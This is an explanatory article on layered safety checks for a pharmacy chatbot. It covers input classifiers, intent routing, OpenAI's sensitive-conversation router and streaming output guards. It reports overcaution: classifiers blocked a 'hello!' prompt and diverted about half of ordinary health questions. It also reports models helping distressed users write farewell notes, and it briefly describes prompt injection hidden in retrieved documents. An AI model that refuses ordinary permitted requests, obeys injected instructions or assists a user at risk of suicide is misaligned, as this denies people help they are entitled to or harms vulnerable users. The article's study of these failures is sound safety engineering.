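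When a safety model writes out its reasoning, the writing takes most of the time. *RealGuard* (2026) compares GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out, with a new model of the same size that reasons internally. The new model cut the delay from 792 ms to 57 ms and raised the F1 score on requests from 81.0 to 82.8. Other products, such as the model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, let the developer choose between a fast mode without reasoning for standard categories and a slower mode with reasoning for complex or unusual policies.

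### How much text the check should read

A check that reads only the latest message will miss anything that depends on earlier ones. For example, if a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot that they can't go on, asks about sleeping tablets, and then writes "How many would it take?", the last message is alarming only when read with the first.

Giving the check the whole conversation has a drawback too, because longer text takes longer to process and the check can miss important details in it. Lek and colleagues placed a harmful phrase at different points in a prompt and added more and more harmless filler. Several guard models did much worse when the phrase came early in a long text. Real conversations differ from filler, but a check could plausibly miss a warning sign in the first message in the same way. The pharmacy could give the check the last few messages along with any warning flags from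 earlier in the conversation.

ECHO's check also receives facts the system recalls from previous sessions. A record of a penicillin allergy could reveal that a seemingly routine question about antibiotics is dangerous, but a record of a past crisis could make harmless questions look suspicious for months. Külçe and colleagues do not compare the check's accuracy with and without these memories.

The chain should check retrieved documents separately from the user's message. The pharmacy's model answers questions using product leaflets, and a paracetamol leaflet describes the symptoms of an overdose. If the leaflet and the question are checked as one text, even "Can I take this with food?" may look like a question about overdoses. Documents from outside the company can also contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack called *prompt injection*, so the chain should inspect them with a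 check that looks for instructions and ignores the medical subject. Such checks can also flag harmless text because of its vocabulary. When Lek and colleagues tested harmless prompts containing words typical of these attacks, Qwen3Guard flagged more of them as the number of such words increased.

A chatbot's own instructions and tool descriptions may also cause false alarms. In June 2026, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the report. Famulare wrote that the input classifier fired on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" The assistant had not yet opened any files or used any tools.

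According to *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-review software, Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the text that Claude Code sends with every request. This text included the names of his connected data sources, and one name contained the words "Global Burden of Disease". His explanation fits the facts, but he inferred it without access to the system's internals. Disconnecting those sources and sending the same greeting again would be a simple test. Anthropic told Claburn's publication, The Register, that it had made the safeguards too strict, but that does not establish which text the classifier was scoring.

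A user's words alone can also cause a flag. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 ordinary health questions into Fable 5 during its first days. Its classifier diverted 243 of them to another model before Fable 5 could answer. It diverted 90% of the questions containing "cancer" and 95% of those containing "survive", but none of the questions about treatment. The sample was the first 500 questions of a larger set in alphabetical order, which may have distorted the mix. The study also predates Anthropic's August revision of the biology classifier. The pharmacy should still test any check it buys on its customers' real questions, sent exactly as the finished product would send them, with all the surrounding text.

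### Checking first or alongside the model

The simplest arrangement is to run the check first and call the main model only if the message passes. Fable 5 worked this way at launch, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation shows the effect on cost, with 412 input tokens and no output tokens. But every user has to wait for the check, including the great majority who ask nothing harmful.

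Alternatively, the software can start the check and the model together and hold back the answer until the check finishes. The user then waits for the longer of two times, the check's and the model's time to its first word, instead of their sum. If the check takes 100 ms and the model takes 600 ms (invented figures), the wait falls from 700 ms to 600 ms, which few customers would notice. If a reasoning model does the check and takes 800 ms, the wait falls from 1,400 ms to 800 ms.

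Running the check and the model at the same time wastes computing power whenever the check blocks the message. If the model can take actions, it might also submit a prescription refill before the check finishes, so the software would have to hold back actions as well as words. At the pharmacy, the router also adds a stricter instruction when the paracetamol question scores 0.45, but a model that started at the same time as the check would already be writing without it. The software would have to discard that draft and start again, so customers with the most sensitive questions would wait longest. A fast check that runs first is therefore better for this design.

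A third option is to show the answer while the check is still running. OpenAI does this in some cases with its internal reasoning model, and intervenes afterwards if the model finds a problem. This keeps the chatbot fast, but the user may already have read the harmful part. It would suit a check that detects customers who abuse the service over time, but would work poorly for one meant to stop users from learning a toxic dose.

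### What an input check cannot know

An input check has to judge a request without knowing how the model will answer, no matter how much text it reads. The model might refuse, misunderstand the question, or give a harmless reply to a request that looked dangerous.

The Qwen Team found that the policies people used to label test data differed more for prompts than for responses, and suggested that the labellers had different philosophies. Some let borderline prompts through because they expect the model to answer safely, while others block them even if the answer might have been harmless. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first depends on how the model behaves.

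The right threshold for an input check therefore depends partly on the model that answers the message. If the pharmacy's supplier releases a new version of the model that gives fuller answers about medicines, passing the paracetamol question at 0.45 becomes riskier, even though the question, the policy and the check have not changed.

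## Routing a conversation by intent

Most messages to the pharmacy's assistant pass the input check and go to the router, which selects what should answer them. The selection depends mainly on the customer's intent, so the router must first match the customer's words to one of the intents on its list.

### How an intent classifier scores a message

An intent classifier usually works like a small safety classifier, but with intents as its labels. It turns the message into a vector (the embedding model's list of numbers), uses its learned weights to compute one raw score, z, per intent, and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax:

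p(intent k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the pharmacy's classifier knows only four intents and receives the message "I need to change my tablets". All the figures here are invented.

| Intent | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Change an order | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| Ask about changing medicine | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Return a product | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Find a shop | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The customer may want to alter a delivery, or may have side effects and want a different drug. A router that always takes the top intent opens the order form, and it will be wrong 54% of the time if the probabilities are accurate. A more careful router also checks the gap between the top two probabilities. Here the gap is only 0.08, so the classifier can hardly separate the two readings.

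### Stored examples and language models

The pharmacy could do without trained weights and compare each message with stored examples. It would keep perhaps twenty customer messages per intent, turn each into a vector, and measure how closely the new message's vector points in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the embedding model treats two messages as nearly the same. The router picks the intent of the closest example, or the most common intent among the closest few. Staff can add an intent in minutes by typing in some examples, whereas a classifier needs retraining. But one badly chosen example can make the router assign messages to the wrong intent, and an embedding model may put "I want to cancel my order" very near "I don't want to cancel my order".

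A language model handles negation and references to earlier messages better. The router gives it descriptions of the intents or available actions to choose from. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Airbnb called Dynamic Response. A large model looks up the information it needs, then decides whether to give information, offer an action such as a cancellation, ask a question or bring in a person. A smaller model writes the reply and cannot change the decision.

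Airbnb tested several models on choosing the right action. With the first set of instructions, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 77.1 and Airbnb's own adapted model reached 70.7. Rewriting the instructions and adding context about the customer's bookings raised Airbnb's model to 78.3, so these changes mattered about as much as the choice of model. But that version's false-positive proportion was 9.8%, above Airbnb's limit of 7%. Airbnb deployed a more cautious version, which missed more of the cases where an action would have helped.

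A language model can also name an action that doesn't exist. Airbnb's previous system did this in about 2% of test turns. In Dynamic Response, ordinary software rejects any action that isn't on the permitted list, and the rate fell to zero. The pharmacy would need the same safeguard.

The main drawback is the delay. In Dynamic Response, the deciding stage, including lookups, took a median of 2.8 seconds, out of 4.8 seconds for the whole reply. An embedding and a small classifier take a few hundredths of a second. The pharmacy could reasonably use a classifier for refills and opening hours, and call a language model only when the classifier's confidence is low.

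### When to answer, ask or hand over

Suppose the pharmacy's router applies these rules in order:

1. Answer if the top probability is at least 0.50 and the lead is at least 0.30.
2. Otherwise, ask one question if the top two probabilities add up to at least 0.75.
3. Otherwise, hand the customer to a member of staff.

"I need to change my tablets" fails the first rule, with a top probability of 0.46 and a lead of 0.08 over the second intent. The top two intents add up to 0.84, so one question should identify the right intent for most customers. The assistant asks, "Do you want to change an order, or ask about a different medicine?"

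| Customer's reply | New top two probabilities | What the router does |
|---|---|---|
| "The delivery, I'm away on Tuesday" | Change an order 0.93, find a shop 0.03 | Answer: open the order |
| "They make me dizzy" | Ask about changing medicine 0.91, return a product 0.04 | Hand over, because the chain reserves this intent for the pharmacist |
| "It's what the other lady told me" | Change an order 0.31, ask about changing medicine 0.29 | Hand over, because the intent is still unclear |

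If the customer replied "Both, really", the assistant would ask another question under the second rule. A sensible limit is one question per request, after which the assistant offers to connect the customer to a person.

The threshold for answering should depend on what a mistake costs. If a question would settle the doubt, the router should answer without asking only when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong route < cost of asking

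where p is the probability of the top intent. If opening the wrong form annoys a customer twice as much as an extra question, the break-even point is p = 0.50. If a wrong route could lead to bad medical advice, and the chain counts that as fifty times worse than a question, the router should ask unless p is above 0.98. One threshold for every intent is therefore hard to defend.

In Dynamic Response, a request such as "I need to change my trip" could trigger the wrong policy when a clarifying question would have been better. One of the reward scores Airbnb used in training also discouraged replies that only asked for clarification when the model already had enough information to suggest a next step. That is a reasonable aim, because customers dislike being asked about things they have already explained, but it makes it more important to distinguish requests that need clarification from those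 that don't.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built by NatWest, a British bank, for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. These are easy to confuse. Broadly, fraud is a payment the customer never authorised, a scam is one they were tricked into making, and a dispute is a disagreement with a seller. The agent asks targeted questions over several turns, summarises the facts, and labels the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive.

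The researchers tested the agent on about 3,000 simulated customers, which language models played from transcripts of real phone calls. With GPT-5, its classification accuracy was 30.6% higher than the bank's older phone-menu system's. When the bank's own specialists played the customers, the gain was 16.0%. The paper doesn't report absolute accuracy, so a bank can't tell how many cases would still go to the wrong team. The smaller gain with human testers is a reason to be careful with simulated customers, who may answer the agent's questions more helpfully than a frightened person would.

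### Messages that fit no intent

Softmax makes out-of-scope messages hard to spot because its probabilities always add up to 1 across the intents on the list, even when none of them fits. Suppose a message gets raw scores of −3.0, −3.2, −4.6 and −4.9, each 5 lower than in the tablets example. The message resembles every intent much less, but its probabilities are still 0.46, 0.38, 0.09 and 0.07.

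Shared vocabulary can also cause classification errors. "Can you change a fifty-pound note?" has nothing to do with medicines or deliveries, but a classifier trained on hundreds of messages about changing orders may give it a high score for that intent. No threshold on the top probability will catch such a confident mistake.

In 2019, Larson and colleagues published the dataset now known as CLINC150 to test how classifiers handle messages that fit none of their intents. It contains 22,500 messages that each fit one of 150 intents, across ten subject areas, and 1,200 that fit none. The classifiers they tested did well at telling the intents apart but struggled to recognise the messages that belonged to none of them.

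Developers can add a "none of these" intent and train the router on out-of-scope examples. This helps with the kinds of message they anticipated, but they can't anticipate everything a person might type. A router that compares messages with stored examples can fall back when even the closest example is too different from the message. Developers can also give a language model the option of choosing no intent, as NatWest does with its agent's "inconclusive" label. NatWest also uses separate input controls to stop some out-of-scope messages earlier, including requests for products the agent isn't authorised to discuss.

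An explicit "none" option can make a large difference, as it did in Airbnb's 2026 results on a slightly different task, identifying which booking a customer means. The old system displayed bookings so readily that only 8.3% of those it displayed were right. The new system, Dynamic Response, can return a booking, return nothing, or ask. It was right for 89.1% of the bookings it returned, but the share of relevant bookings found fell from 75.2% to 67.3%.

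When a chatbot recognises that no option fits, it still has to help the customer. Zhao and colleagues examined 6,945 turns in which the old system had displayed a booking and the new one chose none. The new system gave a correct general answer in 48% of them, brought in a person in 4%, and asked a clarifying question in only 1.4%. Most of the remaining answers were not fully correct. A pharmacy that adds a "none" option should therefore also decide what the chatbot does after choosing it, and a clarifying question would often be better than a guess at a general answer.

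### Why risk comes before the task

A customer writes, "Please refill my sleeping tablets. After tonight I won't be a burden to anyone." The customer wants a refill, but the message also suggests that they may be about to take their own life. A classifier with a single list of intents divides probability among them. It might give 0.83 to "refill a prescription" and 0.12 to "self-harm" (invented figures), and the router would open the refill form, even though a roughly one in eight chance that the customer is suicidal is too high to ignore.

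The pharmacy should instead score the task and the risk separately. The same message can then get 0.95 for "refill a prescription" and 0.92 for self-harm, because the two scores don't have to add up to 1. ECHO, the health assistant whose input check labels messages with nine intents, keeps a separate safe-or-unsafe label for a similar reason.

The pharmacy's policy already puts emergencies first, so the router should follow the risk when the risk and the task call for different routes. Wrongly putting the task first may supply the means for a suicide, whereas wrongly putting the risk first makes the customer wait a little longer for a refill. The assistant should show the emergency number and connect the customer to the pharmacist, but it should still pass on the refill request so that nobody has to ask for it again.

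In Dynamic Response, separate detectors look for safety problems and send those conversations to people, regardless of what the deciding model would have chosen. Airbnb set the safety detector to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms. The company also found that a safety-sensitive problem with getting into a property could need a person even when a help article covered it.

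Leaving both judgements to the answering model is risky. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, report a study by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recent models were less likely than older ones to encourage suicide outright, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user was clearly distressed.

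### Passing customers to people

NatWest also uses separate agents for these judgements. One classifies the case as fraud, a scam or a dispute, and another checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. It then directs the customer to a more suitable channel, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team.

Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for these handovers. At 90% recall, one in ten customers who needed a person would stay with the agent. The test used a set of trigger phrases, so the figures probably apply better to customers who state their difficulties plainly than to those who only hint at them. They also describe the agent as deployed, but their results come from simulated customers, the bank's specialists and test prompts.

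The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate conversations and compared its ratings with people's. The two agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. The bank would therefore need human reviewers to find out how well the agent treats upset customers, and the paper recommends targeted human involvement in such cases.

In a randomised test on real customers, Airbnb gave 1,346 users Dynamic Response and 1,328 the old system. Replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and replies that routed the user to a person after a request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The overall rate at which users reached human staff changed little, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

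Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system was making fewer unnecessary offers without cutting people off from help. The steady number of transfers supports this but doesn't prove it, because the transfers could be going to different customers. The change also removes a fault in the old design. One model both chose the route and wrote the reply, so it could write that a person would help without connecting the customer to anyone. In Dynamic Response, bringing in a person is an explicit action that the software carries out and records.

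The share of users who solved their problem without staff rose by 5.1 percentage points in this test, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12. A later comparison with about 139,000 sessions in each group found a smaller but statistically clear gain of about 1.8 points.

### How ChatGPT routes sensitive conversations

OpenAI routes by risk on a much larger scale, but its router chooses between models. GPT-5, launched in August 2025, came with a router that picked a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model for each message. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI announced that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.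 Unlike handovers that follow a blocked request, this routing doesn't depend on a refusal.

Later that month, users noticed that a model they had not selected was answering some of their messages. Lex, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September and describes a switch to an undocumented model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". According to The Decoder, Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona. Users also identified what seemed to be another model for requests that might be illegal. Because Lex worked from outside OpenAI, he or she could show that particular messages were diverted, but not how often this happened across ChatGPT.

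Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a safety router for sensitive and emotional topics, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He said that the router worked message by message, that any switch to another model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. His description was broader than "acute distress", which the original announcement had given only as an example.

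When a chatbot switches models per message, a user who makes one sad remark soon gets their chosen model back. But the tone can change from one reply to the next, possibly when a distressed user would find that most unsettling.

Much of the anger was about disclosure. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that users could not turn the feature off and could not easily tell when it was active. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose their model. Naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. The Decoder had reported that hovering over ChatGPT's "Regenerate" button showed which model had written an answer, so OpenAI had an obvious place to add a visible label, and could have done so without letting users disable the protection.

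On 3 October, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that the updated model handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model and could answer faster. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. That figure measures the quality of the replies, not how many people in distress the router missed or how many others it diverted unnecessarily.

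OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to take earlier turns into account so that it can recognize danger that builds up slowly. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes, kept for a limited time, about serious warning signs in previous chats. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. These tests used deliberately difficult cases, so the gains in ordinary use may differ.

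The same month, OpenAI began letting adults name someone whom it may notify after automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can also receive alerts. But in October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alerts arrived. The test doesn't show whether the system failed to detect the danger or detected it and failed at a later step.

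By late 2026, ChatGPT's router had stopped choosing between fast and reasoning modes for many subscribers, which was its original purpose, but had continued to switch models for safety after that ended. In June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, users could still let ChatGPT switch between the two modes automatically or turn that off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 September announced the end of this automatic switching on the Plus and Pro plans, but added that ChatGPT could still switch for safety. An October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated the exception. The early December version omits it but doesn't announce an end to safety switching, so the practice probably continues. The model that ChatGPT switches to has changed again, because OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February.

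### Signs of misrouting in the logs

Customers rarely report that a router chose the wrong intent. They try again, give up, or repeat the same exchange, and the pharmacy can look for these patterns in its records. Each message's log entry should include the top two intents with their probabilities, any risk flag, the chosen route, and what happened next. Dynamic Response records each step of its decision this way, so engineers can tell a wrong route from a badly worded reply.

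*Repeated rephrasing* means that a customer sends several messages in a row with similar meanings. The chain can measure similarity with the cosine formula it uses for stored examples, and count the chats in which a customer sends two similar messages without completing a task in between. If this happens in 4% of all chats but in 19% of those that start with "change an order" (invented figures), staff should read a sample of that 19%. They may find that many of the customers wanted a different medicine, which would suggest adding examples or raising the threshold for that intent.

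*Abandoned chats* are harder to interpret. A customer who leaves after reading the opening hours probably got what they wanted, while one who leaves halfway through a refill form probably didn't. The chain should compare abandonment rates within each route and check whether the same customer phones or starts a new chat within a day. A sudden rise on one route after a change to the router is better evidence of a routing problem than a long-standing high rate.

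*Loops* appear as a repeated sequence of routes. For example, a customer with an expired prescription asks for a refill and gets the refill form. The form rejects the request and returns them to the chat, where they ask again and the router opens the same form. Each routing decision looks correct on its own because the customer does want a refill, so a dashboard that only measures the classifier's accuracy won't show the problem. The router should count visits to each route and hand the customer to a person instead of reopening a form that has already failed.

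Staff can use these signs to decide where to look, but they also need the right answer for each message. NatWest got labels for evaluating its agent by linking old case records to phone transcripts. The pharmacy could record which team finally solved each customer's problem and compare that with the router's first choice. Before changing the router, it could also run logged messages through both the old and new versions, as Airbnb did, without showing customers the new version's replies. But the team that closed a case may not have been the best one for it, and a replayed log can't show how a customer would have answered a question that the old router never asked.

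## Checking the answer before and while it is shown

Once the router has sent a message to the language model, the pharmacy chain can check the answer the customer will read. It has to decide what to look for and how much of the answer to hold back during the check.

### What only the answer reveals

A harmless question can get a harmful answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, collected about 29,000 prompts with their answers. Of the 12,837 harmful answers, 160 were responses to harmless prompts, so even a perfect input check would have let them through. It would also have blocked 6,091 harmful prompts that had received safe answers. These counts don't show how often either happens in ordinary use, because many of the harmful answers came from a model whose safeguards had been removed.

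A pharmacy customer might ask the chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?", and the model might wrongly say yes. A safety classifier could easily pass that reply because its wording doesn't sound dangerous. To catch the error, the chain needs a factual check that compares the answer with the product leaflet. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, gives an instruction that makes such checks easier by requiring the model to use only the documents it receives, cite them by number, and return a fixed sentence if they don't contain the answer. Ordinary software can then confirm that a cited document exists, but a person or another model still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

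An answer can also leak personal data. PLLuM's safeguard, Guard, looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and national identity numbers in prompts and answers, and replaces them with placeholders. The pharmacy couldn't replace every name, because a refill confirmation needs the customer's own. It could instead compare the details with the signed-in customer's account and remove any that belong to someone else.

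Format errors are the easiest faults to find. If the refill system expects a prescription number and a collection date, a few lines of code can reject an answer that lacks the number or gives the date as 31 February.

### Hold everything, hold a little, or hold nothing

Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, showing the words as the model generates them. Suppose, for illustration, that the pharmacy's model writes 80 tokens a second, a long answer has 400 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The chain could time its checks in one of three ways.

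| Timing | Wait for the first words, once the model starts writing | Unchecked text the customer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 5.2 seconds | None |
| Hold a buffer of 50 tokens | About 0.8 seconds | None |
| Show text at once and check every 50 tokens | None | Up to about 66 tokens |

The buffer takes 50 / 80 = 0.625 seconds to fill, and the first check brings the wait to about 0.8 seconds. The delay doesn't grow after that, because each check finishes while the model is still writing the next 50 tokens. If a check took longer than 0.625 seconds, the display would fall further behind with every batch.

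Without a buffer, the worst case is a harmful passage that begins just after a check has copied the text. The model writes 50 tokens before the next check starts and 0.2 × 80 = 16 more while it runs, so the customer sees 66 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Stating a toxic dose takes about five words, so removing the text from the screen afterwards may be too late.

A buffer can hold fewer than 50 tokens. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds one sentence at a time, about 10 tokens on average, and checks it while the model writes the next. In the paper's simulation, a typical answer had 160 tokens and each check took 36 ms. Pausing the model for all 16 checks delayed the end of the answer by 576 ms, but overlapping the checks with the writing delayed it by only 36 ms at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. Holding back the whole answer for a single check also adds only 36 ms to the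 finishing time, but at 80 tokens a second the user would look at an empty screen for two seconds. Developers should therefore measure the wait for the first words too.

Suppliers differ in when they check streamed text. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails holds and scans each batch of text by default, which adds some delay but improves accuracy. It also has an asynchronous mode. When Microsoft (2023) announced an asynchronous filter for its OpenAI service, it acknowledged that users might see some harmful text before the warning arrived, and limited the feature to approved customers, a restriction it has since dropped. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, developers still pay for the tokens generated before a classifier stops a stream.

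The pharmacy could choose when to show an answer based on its route. Refill confirmations are short, and software can't validate their format until they are complete, so the pharmacy should hold each one until it has been checked in full. It should do the same for any message that carries a warning flag. In the opening example, the system could discard the draft containing a toxic amount of paracetamol only because the customer hadn't seen any of it. A sentence buffer would suit ordinary questions about leaflets.

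Each check should cover the answer so far as well as the newest batch. Otherwise, a phone number split across two batches may not match a pattern in either. The check should also include the customer's question. An *exchange classifier*, for example, judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

### Why labels for complete answers are not enough

The simplest streaming check runs an ordinary classifier, trained on complete answers, repeatedly as the text grows. Li and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its F1 score (averaged over harmful and harmless answers) was 92.8 on complete answers but 78.6 when it judged the text after every token. It still caught 98% of the harmful answers, but the share of harmless answers it flagged rose from about 7% to 37%. The classifier had learned to judge finished text, and a long answer gave it hundreds of chances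 to make a mistake.

Such a classifier can also react too late. Yu and colleagues trained one version of their check only on complete answers and another on both complete and partial answers. On one public test set, the first version caught 54% of harmful answers by the end of the first sentence, and the second caught 83%.

Training on partial answers requires labels for them. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that copying the complete answer's label onto every earlier piece marks openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever the answer later turns harmful. In Li and colleagues' data, only about a third of the words in harmful answers carried a harmful label. That share depends partly on their method, which labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence and ignored words such as "of".

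A classifier can still learn from copied labels. It also sees "The" at the start of many harmless answers, so it can learn that the word is weak evidence of harm. Kavumba and colleagues note that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learned from labels of this kind, and those classifiers stopped most jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests. But what a classifier learns depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples. If half the training answers are harmful, an answer that starts with "The" will seem as likely to be harmful as harmless, and the classifier will need many more examples to correct for the misleading labels.

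### Qwen3Guard's streaming version

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming model as well as the guard model for complete texts. The streaming model adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a language model. One labels the user's message, and the other labels every token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. The model stores its computation for earlier tokens, so it processes each token only once. A guard model that restarted from the beginning of the answer every 32 tokens would process 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token answer.

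To train it, the Qwen Team had to find the token at which each harmful answer becomes harmful:

1. Several language models continue the answer from a given token, and the guard model for complete texts judges each result.
2. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate.
3. A large model then judges only the text up to that token, without guessing what comes next.
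4. The first token that fails both tests is the boundary. It and all later tokens get the complete answer's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

The third step is necessary because some models write harmful continuations of a harmful conversation regardless of its last word. Without this step, the method would wrongly attribute those continuations to harmless words.

The system flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so a single stray label doesn't stop the answer. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete texts. People also marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and in nearly 86% of them the first flag fell in that sentence. Detection was slower when the text included a model's written reasoning, with about 67% of cases flagged within 128 tokens, a delay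 of up to 1.6 seconds at 80 tokens a second.

Kavumba and colleagues changed what the classifier learns. Their model, StreamGuard, doesn't look for a boundary but forecasts how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. The training target for a partial answer y to a prompt x is

v(x, y) = (1/M) Σ J(x, y + cₘ)

where c₁ to c_M are M sampled continuations and J is a judge's score from 0 to 1. The researchers used 16 continuations, four from each of four models. Suppose the pharmacy's model has written, "The amount that would damage an adult's liver is". The text doesn't yet contain a number, so a boundary label could still be "safe". If the judge gives a score of 1 to 12 of the 16 continuations and 0 to the rest, the forecast is 0.75, and the check can stop the answer before the number appears.

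The same forecast would stop a model that was about to write "something I can't tell you, but please call this number". The result also depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only a Llama model to write them, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers on time, compared with 85.9% when they used only a Qwen model. A pharmacy whose model is more careful than the ones used in training can expect more false alarms.

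On the same 813 answers, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. The test is lenient because it contains no harmless answers and counts any flag before the end of the marked sentence as on time, so a check that flagged the first word of every answer would score 100%. In 91% of the answers, the marked sentence is also the first one, so the test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful later. On a separate test of harmless answers to alarming questions, false positive rates were low, at 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard.

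*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises Qwen3Guard for stopping answers too early. People marked the first harmful token in 300 answers, and Qwen3Guard tended to flag an answer before that token, which the paper attributes to a reliance on keywords. But every answer in the sample became harmful, so an early flag may equally have been a correct forecast. The paper's method needs no labels for individual tokens. It finds features inside an existing guard model that are more active on unsafe text, and adds up their activity as each token arrives. *PGuard* (2026) needs labels for training, but for segments rather than individual tokens. It uses the internal activations of a language model, which a pharmacy that rents its model usually can't access.

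SentGuard, which judges whole sentences, did better than Qwen3Guard's streaming version in Yu and colleagues' tests. On the public test set WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 52.8% and wrongly flagged 4.0%. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. Some of those sets contain harmless answers chosen to be difficult, so SentGuard should wrongly flag fewer answers to cough syrup questions, but the pharmacy would have to measure this.

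A sentence also gives the check more evidence than a token does, and the time the check takes is no longer a strong reason to avoid it. The streaming classifiers that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision, less than the 12.5 ms that a model needs for one token at 80 tokens a second. Waiting for more evidence is riskier without a buffer, because the user can read the flagged words in the meantime. Li and colleagues varied how many flagged tokens their own classifier needed before it stopped an answer. Raising the number from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. With a short buffer, the pharmacy can wait for several flags before it releases anything.

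### Repairing an answer

When an output check flags an answer, the system can ask the model to try again, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes. Retrying makes sense when the question was reasonable and the fault is small, such as one unsupported sentence in a useful answer about hay fever tablets.

PLLuM's Guard has a repair step of this kind. Guard sits between the user and the model, so all text passes through it in both directions. It combines lists of banned words and patterns with three classifiers for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. When it handles complete answers, it works as follows:

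1. Guard waits for the whole answer and runs every check.
2. If the answer breaks a rule, Guard sends the model a correction prompt, which asks it to revise or remove the offending passage.
3. Guard checks the new version and delivers it if it passes. The operator can also have Guard send a fixed text instead of a repaired answer.

An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items for Guard, 1,000 that it should stop and 600 that it should allow. The developers never trained Guard on these items. Kocoń and colleagues report 94% accuracy on both neutral and adversarial prompts. On the adversarial prompts, precision was 0.97 and recall was 0.92, so Guard missed about 8% of those it should have stopped. They also report that Guard reduced unsafe answers about tenfold.

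These results are for Guard as a whole. The paper doesn't report how often correction prompts worked or whether the repaired answers were still useful. The classifiers' separate results suggest that some repairs were unnecessary. The verbal aggression classifier had a precision of 0.64, so 36% of the texts it flagged in testing were harmless. Each false flag could make the model rewrite a good answer.

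Guard can't repair an answer while streaming it. It releases each sentence as soon as the sentence passes, so by the time one fails, the user has already read the earlier ones. A rewrite might contradict them or no longer follow from them. Kocoń and colleagues therefore turn correction off in this mode, and Guard ends the stream and sends a refusal at the first violation. Correcting the answer instead would require the user's app to replace text already on the screen.

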